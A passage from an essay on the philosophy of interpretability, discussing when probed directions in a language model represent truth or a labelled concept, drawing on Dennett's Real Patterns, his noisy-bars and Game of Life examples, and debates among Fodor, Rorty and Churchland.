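- **Coherence:** it treats related statements consistently, including negations, rewordings and logical combinations.
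- **Uniformity:** researchers can read it in the same way whether the subject is cities, numbers or people.
- **Use:** the model relies on it to produce its output.

A state can meet each condition more or less fully. Use was already a condition for an internal state to represent anything at all, and the other conditions are meant to narrow down what it represents.

Accuracy is not enough, because researchers can test it only with statements whose truth they know. For such statements, "true" usually coincides with "true and easy to check online" and with "accepted by scientists". Researchers can test coherence without knowing the answer. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but a state that gives a probability of 0.7 to "The number is even" should give 0.3 to "The number is not even". In 2022 Collin Burns and colleagues trained probes to look for this kind of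 consistency. However, Herrmann and Levinstein point out that many other properties are consistent in the same way. If most Westerners believe a statement, for example, they usually don't believe its negation.

Even all four conditions together do not rule out some rival interpretations. Expert acceptance, for example, is fairly accurate and coherent, applies to many subjects, and could guide what a model writes. To distinguish it from truth, researchers would need false statements that experts accept, but if researchers knew of any, experts would presumably stop accepting them. Truth is easier to distinguish from popular opinion because there are many well-known misconceptions.

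Friedman and Duede argue that probes also have trouble distinguishing beliefs from what the philosopher Michael Bratman calls acceptance, which means taking something for granted when deciding what to do. A barrister may accept in court that her client is innocent without believing it. Beliefs respond to evidence and should not change just because the stakes do, whereas what people accept often depends on what they are doing and how much is at risk. We can tell which attitude someone has by changing the evidence and the stakes separately and observing what they do. Friedman and Duede conclude that interpretability should start from a model's behaviour in many settings and use internal methods as one of its tools. They draw on a similar argument about neuroscience that John Krakauer and colleagues made in 2017.

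This is a good objection to a probe that researchers have tested on a single list of sentences. It is less clear that behaviour should come first. If a model stops relying on a statement when the stakes rise, it may have changed its estimate of whether the statement is true, or it may have become more cautious. If a truth probe gives the same result at low and high stakes while the behaviour changes, caution is the better explanation. The argument therefore supports testing models in more varied settings, but researchers can do this with internal methods as well as behavioural ones.

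### Dennett's noisy bars

If a label passes all these tests, we can still ask whether it describes something real or is only a convenient summary. In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) raised this question about beliefs. We can predict what people will do very successfully by attributing beliefs and desires to them, but philosophers disagree about whether this success shows that beliefs exist.

Dennett started with a simpler case, in which a computer printed ten rows of 90 dots. Each row alternated ten black dots with ten white ones, so together the rows formed five black squares in a line, a pattern he called "bar code". The computer then printed several versions with different amounts of random noise. The squares are almost perfect in one version and still easy to see in another with 25% noise. In the noisiest version, nobody could tell that there had been any squares.

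According to Dennett, data contain a real pattern if there is a more efficient way to describe them than listing every item. Listing all 900 dots takes 900 bits. We could instead describe the bars and then list the exceptions. If a fraction q of the dots is the wrong colour, the list of exceptions takes about

900 × (−q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂(1 − q)) bits

Specifying the exceptions takes about 73 bits when 1% of the dots are wrong and 730 when 25% are. Adding a short description of the bars keeps the total below the original 900 bits in both cases, so the pattern is real whether or not anyone notices it. When half the dots are wrong, the exceptions alone take 900 bits, so describing the bars saves nothing.

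Dennett's next example is closer to a neural network. In John Conway's Game of Life, the cells of a grid turn on and off according to one simple rule. A glider is an arrangement of five cells that changes shape at each step and returns to its original shape after four steps, one square further along a diagonal. Someone who knows about gliders can predict where one will be without working out what every cell does, although a collision might prove her wrong. Similarly, a network's weights determine exactly what it will do, but a researcher who knows about its features may be able to make quicker and riskier predictions.

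### Four views of a feature that predicts well

Dennett compared his position with those of several other philosophers. In a blog post about interpretability, Goedecke points out that people could take the same range of positions on the concepts researchers find in networks.

Jerry Fodor thought that beliefs are real only if the pattern we see in people's behaviour matches structures in their brains. On this view, even if "the speaker is apologising" predicts when a direction is active, the direction represents this only if a mechanism in the network produces a definite state for apologies and any exceptions come from interference with it. Dennett's bars met this condition, because the program first specified perfect bars and then added noise.

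Dennett showed that a pattern can also arise without any step specifying where its edges should be. He scattered dots densely around five centres and more thinly between them. A program then repeatedly picked three dots in a vertical line and gave all three the colour of the majority, which produced fairly sharp bars. Dennett and Paul Churchland suspected that language has a similar effect on beliefs, making our complicated inner states look more definite than they are. An English label may do the same to a feature. A direction that responds to many shades of regret, politeness and embarrassment can look like an apology detector once someone calls it that.

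The dispute between Fodor and Dennett is hard to settle for people, but researchers can examine how a network produces a feature. Fodor's view seems right about the network that adds numbers using circles, at least once training has removed its memorised answers. The many local rules in Othello-GPT look more like Dennett's second process.

Dennett took Rorty to hold that the pattern exists only in the eyes of the people who see it. He objected that this view makes it impossible to distinguish ordinary psychology from astrology, which also has devoted followers. He wrote that people have become rich by selling the patterns astrologers see, but never by betting on them. In interpretability, some labels similarly predict a feature's activity on new text, while others only sound plausible. Rorty could accept this difference in predictive success and still deny that calling one of the patterns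 real adds anything to it.

Churchland expected neuroscience to replace talk of beliefs with something better. Similarly, features may well be a temporary vocabulary for describing neural networks, as single neurons turned out to be for many purposes. But Dennett doubted that a more accurate vocabulary would always replace a simpler one, because the added accuracy can require too much effort. A list of every weight is enough to predict a network's output perfectly, but like a list of all 900 dots in Dennett's example image, it takes much more effort to use than a simpler description.

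### Whether usefulness is enough

Dennett's test is a good way to tell whether a pattern exists, but it doesn't establish what the pattern is in. The philosopher James McAllister has raised a related problem about science, which is that data contain many patterns and only some are evidence of a phenomenon in the world. The labels that Heap and colleagues obtained for random networks described real patterns, but these came from the text, and the networks had merely passed them on. Researchers need to compare a trained network with an untrained one before they can attribute a pattern to learning, and they need interventions before they can say that the pattern plays a role in producing the output.

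Usefulness for one purpose also may not carry over to another. In 2025 Neel Nanda and colleagues proposed that interpretability researchers should judge their progress by how well they do on practical test tasks, chosen so that success would bring them closer to a larger goal such as safety. Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a test task is informative only if it rules out explanations that would also pass the test but fail at the larger goal. They mention probes built on sparse autoencoders, some of which worked on their training data but failed on other kinds of data.

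Even when a pattern belongs to the network, it may not determine which label is correct. Dennett imagined two interpreters, Brown and Jones, who attribute somewhat different beliefs to a woman named Ella. They usually make the same predictions. When they disagree, sometimes one is right and sometimes the other, and neither could use these cases to improve. Both predict Ella well over the long run, yet they might disagree about something as serious as whether she will kill herself. Dennett held that no deeper fact would make one of them right about what she really believes. He thought Davidson's comparison of rival interpretations to the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales was too reassuring, because the two scales never lead to different predictions.

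The labels "apologising" and "sorry" would be in this position if each had matched the direction on 25 of the 50 sentences that separate them. Both would be right on 880 of the 1,000 sentences, or 88%, and the ratio between their probabilities would be 9⁰ = 1. But each label was supposed to be right on 90% of those 50 sentences too, so a result of 25 would count heavily against both, and the researcher should look for a third label.

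She is more likely than Brown and Jones to find one, because she can examine what activates the direction. It may respond to regret, in which case it would be active on "She was sorry to see him go" and on the request for forgiveness about the vase, but not on "The company apologises for any inconvenience". This label would explain why each of the other labels succeeded where it did.

She might instead find dozens of small rules, some sensitive to particular words and others to the situation, with no short description that covers them all. The weights would still determine exactly when the direction is active and what effect it has, but there would be no fact about whether it means "apologising" or "contains the word 'sorry'". She could keep using either label to predict how the direction responds to ordinary text, but not to sentences like those 50.
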